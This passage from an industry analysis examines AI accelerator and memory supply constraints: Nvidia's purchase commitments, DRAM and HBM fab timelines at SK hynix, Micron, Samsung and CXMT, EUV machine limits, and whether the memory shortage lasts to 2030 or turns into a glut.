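Nvidia protected itself from the shortages by committing to large purchases in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between July and October, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing what it sold in the October quarter, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. In August it had $160 billion of memory commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If these are part of the $279 billion, memory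 made up more than half of that total.

Nvidia's good results are weak evidence against a shortage, because a buyer that makes commitments on this scale can get the parts it needs by reserving them before others do. Google's difficulty in getting N3 wafers fits this pattern. Amazon designs its own accelerators but agreed in August to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

For companies that rent accelerators, committing early mainly meant paying lower prices. A laboratory that had leased 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour would pay about $350 million a year less than one that signed at $2.40, and its cloud provider would earn that much less. Patel said that more than 98% of the computing capacity of CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, was on contracts of over three years, so it could charge more only for new capacity. Cloud companies with shorter contracts could raise their prices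 as soon as those contracts ended.

Patel said OpenAI had signed very large contracts early, while Anthropic had been more careful because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew too slowly. When demand for its models surged, Anthropic had to turn to less established providers, pay more for capacity at short notice or share revenue with the cloud companies that ran its models. Patel still expected it to have 5 or 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, only slightly less than OpenAI.

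## How fast memory capacity can grow

Memory makers started planning new factories too late to relieve the shortage in 2026. Patel said in March that memory prices took about a year to reflect AI's needs and that manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. He expected no significant new factory space until late 2027 or 2028.

### From a decision to a finished stack

A fab takes about two years to build, according to Patel. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* estimates at least two years to build and equip one. TechInsights' *The HBM race* gives five years from concept to volume production, probably because it includes planning before construction and the increase in output after it. In its June earnings call, Micron (2026) blamed slow construction on permits, energy infrastructure and a shortage of skilled building workers.

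Once the first cleanroom is ready, a memory maker installs tools and adjusts the process until enough dies work. SK hynix plans to open the first cleanroom at its new Yongin site in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter, eight to ten months later. Engineers can't speed this up much, because a chip takes about three months to make and they have to wait for the results of each full run.

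HBM then needs TSVs, stacking, extra tests and customer approval. The table gives a rough time for each step. The approval time is roughly how long HBM4 took to pass Nvidia's tests after all three companies had begun mass production.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Building, up to the first cleanroom | 2 years |
| Installing tools and making the first production wafers | 8–10 months |
| Extra production time for HBM compared with DDR5 | 1.5–2 months |
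| Customer approval | 4 months |

The steps would take a little over three years if done one after another, but companies do several at once. Micron expects its new packaging plant in Singapore to add significant HBM capacity from the first half of 2027, about when its next DRAM fab starts. Approval can take longer for some customers than for others. In June, Micron was shipping HBM4 in volume for its main customer's platform, while several other customers had only received samples to test.

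By these times, HBM made from Yongin's first wafers would reach customers in the first half of 2028.

### What each manufacturer is building

SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju is the main new source of HBM for early 2027. The company expected it to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). SK hynix's next capacity increase after that has to wait for its first fab in Yongin. By mid-November the company had finished the frame for the fab's first phase, which was 85% complete overall (이, 2026, *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*). The fab stacks three production floors instead of using the usual flat layout (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*).

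Micron has brought its schedule forward. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in the second half of 2027, but by June 2026 it expected them in the middle of that year. It had also bought an existing fab at Tongluo in Taiwan, which saved it the time needed to construct a building. These were the main dates by November 2026:

| Site | Progress | Expected output |
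|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | In production | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| Micron Tongluo, existing fab | Bought from another chipmaker | Significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho, first fab | Under construction | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first fab | First cleanroom due in February 2027 | First production wafers in Q4 2027 |
| Micron Idaho, second fab | Under construction | First wafers in late 2028 |

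Micron is also building a second cleanroom at Tongluo and broke ground on a New York site in January 2026. Its capital spending will be about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and higher in the second half. According to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*, most of the increase will pay for buildings, so the extra spending will not produce memory for some time.

In August, SK hynix's board approved about 54 trillion won for two more fabs, Y2 at Yongin and M17 at Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). If construction started immediately and took two years, the first wafers would come out around the second quarter of 2029. The company has brought its whole Yongin plan forward by 12 years but warned that even this would not meet the demand it projects (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

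Samsung's capacity growth in 2026 came mainly from existing sites, including NAND lines it was converting to DRAM. Its next large addition is a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek. In November 2025, Samsung said it planned to start running that line in 2028.

### What China's CXMT could add

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely source of extra supply outside the three big companies. But US export controls restrict the equipment it can buy for advanced DRAM. It also can't get extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because the only maker, ASML of the Netherlands, does not sell them to China. Patel expects China to have its own working EUV machines by 2030, but not to be making many.

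CXMT can still make useful memory without EUV. Micron makes its HBM4 on 1-beta, a process that doesn't use EUV. The lack of EUV will matter more as the other companies move to denser processes that use it.

The big three hold all but roughly 8% of the DRAM market. Even if CXMT had all of that 8% and raised its output by half in a year, world DRAM supply would grow by only about 4%. CXMT's share of bits could be somewhat higher than its share of revenue if its memory sells for less.

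The extra supply could help accelerator makers even if CXMT made no HBM. If Chinese phone and PC makers bought CXMT's memory, the big three could use the wafers that had served those customers to make HBM. At a trade ratio of three, the wafers for 4% of the world's DRAM bits would yield enough HBM to cover about 15% of 2026 demand. This estimate is favourable because it assumes that the big three would have the tools to convert the wafers and would not use those wafers for server DDR5.

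### More wafers and more bits per wafer

Manufacturers can make more DRAM bits by building new fabs to process more wafers or by adopting new processes that fit more bits on each wafer. Micron expects to begin volume production on its next process in the second half of 2027. If each new process adds 30% more bits per wafer, as 1-gamma did, and one arrives every two and a half years, density grows by about 11% a year. Over the past decade, it grew by only about 7% a year.

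HBM's rising share of wafers cancels part of these gains. If h is HBM's share of DRAM wafers and R is the trade ratio, then:

total DRAM bits = wafers × DDR5 bits per wafer × (1 − h + h ÷ R)

TrendForce expects HBM's share to rise from 22% to 30% during 2027. At a ratio of three, that would reduce the part in brackets from 0.853 to 0.800 and lower total bits by about 6%, offsetting nearly all of a 7% gain in density.

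The table combines the 7% gain in density with an illustrative 10% increase in wafers. If HBM's share and the trade ratio stayed the same, total bits would grow by 17.7%.

| Trade ratio | Growth in total bits | Growth in HBM bits | Growth in other DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in both years | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| 4 in both years | 9% | 61% | 6% |
| Rises from 3 to 4 | 7% | 20% | 6% |

Phone, PC and server makers get the same 6% in every row because their supply depends on how many wafers are left for them. The ratio determines how much HBM comes from the wafers used for it. A rise from three to four within one year is an extreme case, but it would cut HBM growth from 61% to 20%. TrendForce's forecast of 50–60% growth in HBM shipments for 2027 fits a nearly constant ratio much better, at least if wafer capacity grows by about 10%.

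With the ratio constant at three, manufacturers would need about 20% more wafers to increase total bits by 20% in such a year, but only 12% more if HBM's share stayed the same. Micron expects demand for HBM to keep growing faster than demand for other DRAM until 2028, so this pressure will probably continue.

It is unclear how fast total supply is growing now. In June, Micron forecast that the industry's DRAM shipments would grow by a percentage in the low to mid-20s in 2026. Counterpoint's estimate for the third quarter was only about 4% higher than a year earlier. Both could be right only if growth was much faster in the other quarters or the two companies count shipments differently.

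### Whether EUV machines become the limit

Patel argued in March that EUV machines would become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. Until then, he said, manufacturers would have no room for more of the machines. TSMC uses EUV for N3, and memory makers use it for their newer DRAM, so a shortage of EUV machines would limit both logic and memory wafers.

His calculation starts with the wafers for one gigawatt of Rubins, which are 55,000 on N3, 6,000 on N5 and 170,000 for DRAM. An N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all three kinds at about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

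75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

Two million passes would therefore keep 3.4 machines busy for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines and that ASML would deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That adds up to about 700 machines by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

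Two hundred gigawatts is nearly nine times the roughly 23 gigawatts of accelerators sold in 2026. Whether chipmakers reach that limit depends on how fast demand grows and how many machines they use for other products. The table below starts with 275 machines and adds ASML's deliveries, assuming they rise steadily after 2027. It includes each machine from the year after delivery, because assembling and testing one at the customer's site takes many months. The last two columns start from 23 gigawatts in 2026.

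| Year | Machines available | Gigawatts if all make AI chips | Gigawatts if half do | Demand if it doubles yearly | Demand if it grows 50% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 345 | 99 | 49 | 46 | 35 |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 | 61 | 92 | 52 |
| 2029 | 512 | 146 | 73 | 184 | 78 |
| 2030 | 605 | 173 | 86 | 368 | 116 |

If demand doubles every year, chipmakers run short of machines in 2028 or 2029, as Patel predicted. If it grows by 50% a year, they run short in 2029 if half the machines are used for AI, and in 2031 or later if all of them are. Doubling for four years would require AI companies to buy 16 times as many gigawatts in 2030 as in 2026. At Patel's figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost more than $18 trillion, so growth would almost certainly slow before then.

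ASML's plans have changed since March. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If these increases apply to the number of EUV machines, ASML could build 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, well above Patel's figures. But the machines already installed make up most of the total. Even if ASML kept building 118 a year after 2028, chipmakers would have about 670 machines in 2030 instead of 605, an increase of 11%.

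ASML also said that this capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 and that it was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*). Some customers wanted to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Patel seems to have underestimated ASML's output but correctly predicted that its customers would want more machines than it could build.

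His figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt is probably too high for 2026. After subtracting the logic wafers, the figure implies about five EUV passes per DRAM wafer, but Micron's HBM4 needs none. If no DRAM needed EUV, a gigawatt would take only about two machines. However, Micron uses EUV for 1-gamma, plans to use it more in later processes, and has signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML. The assumption of five passes should become more accurate as DRAM makers adopt newer processes.

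Patel also left out improvements in the machines to keep the calculation simple. ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would let each machine process more wafers. Manufacturers also hope to eventually stack memory cells vertically within a die. This 3D DRAM would yield far more bits per EUV pass, but Patel does not expect it until the end of this decade or early in the next, and fabs would need many new tools to make it.

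Chipmakers could easily afford more EUV machines. The three and a half needed for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the total cost. ASML has trouble building machines faster because it depends on specialised suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors, and a tiny defect can ruin a mirror. Paying more would help AI companies outbid phone makers for machines, but it would take years to increase the supply.

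### Shortage until 2030 or a glut by 2028

SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It argues that AI makes companies more productive and earns them new revenue, so they use more AI and invest in more data centres. It also expects spending to spread from a few large technology companies to other businesses and governments.

Micron is nearly as confident. In June it expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, but by the end of September it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). TechInsights, which does not sell memory, also thinks the gap will last until late in the decade.

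By July, a rally in memory stocks had stalled because investors worried that record AI spending could lead to oversupply, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also names overcapacity as a risk. IDC (2026) expects the shortage to last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market, but not indefinitely.

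On current schedules, several of the new fabs will only just be starting production in 2027, so a glut that year is unlikely unless demand falls. They will produce much more in 2028. TSMC's new N3 fabs will be increasing output at around the same time, which should raise demand for HBM, but only if AI companies are still buying more accelerators.

The balance between DRAM supply and demand depends heavily on AI spending. Suppose data centres use half of all DRAM, supply grows by 20% in 2028, and other demand stays flat. Data centres would then have to use 40% more DRAM to absorb the new supply. If they used only 20% more, supply would exceed demand by about 9%. Unmet demand from earlier years would absorb some of the surplus, and phone and PC makers would buy more as prices fell. But DRAM prices more than tripled in 2026 without a large fall in supply, so even a modest surplus could bring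 them down sharply.

SK hynix plans to limit this risk by constructing buildings early but opening their cleanrooms in stages and installing tools only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Having the buildings already in place could shorten a later expansion by up to two years. The company could also keep memory scarce by leaving the space empty.

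### How firm the long-term agreements are

SK hynix has signed agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices under these agreements can move with the market within an agreed range, so the company can be more certain of how much it will sell than of how much it will earn.

Micron says its agreements usually run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, and are "take-or-pay", which means that customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it. The largest agreements generally cap the price of existing products at the market price in the second quarter of 2026 and also set a minimum price. Micron says that even at the minimum it would earn a higher gross margin than at the peak of any past cycle.

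| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum revenue still to come | about $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |

In June the agreements covered only about 20% of the DRAM that Micron expected to sell over their term. By September customers had committed to buy more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most negotiations were about 2028.

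Spread over the remaining years to the end of 2030, the guaranteed minimum of $150 billion is about $35 billion a year, or only 16% of Micron's annual revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Micron expects to earn much more than that from the agreements, but its revenue could still fall sharply if prices and uncommitted sales dropped, even if no customer broke a contract.

Customers might also try to renegotiate, as memory makers did with some HBM contracts in 2025. The deposits and other commitments equal about a fifth of Micron's guaranteed minimum, so breaking a contract would be expensive. Large cloud companies can probably afford to honour their agreements, but a customer that ran out of money could not pay in full.

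The price limits suggest that Micron is less certain of a long shortage than its forecasts imply. It accepts a cap on those sales, which gives up some of the profit if prices rise further, in return for protection if they fall. It would have little reason to do this if it were sure prices would stay high until 2030, although the deposits and predictable orders also help it finance new fabs.
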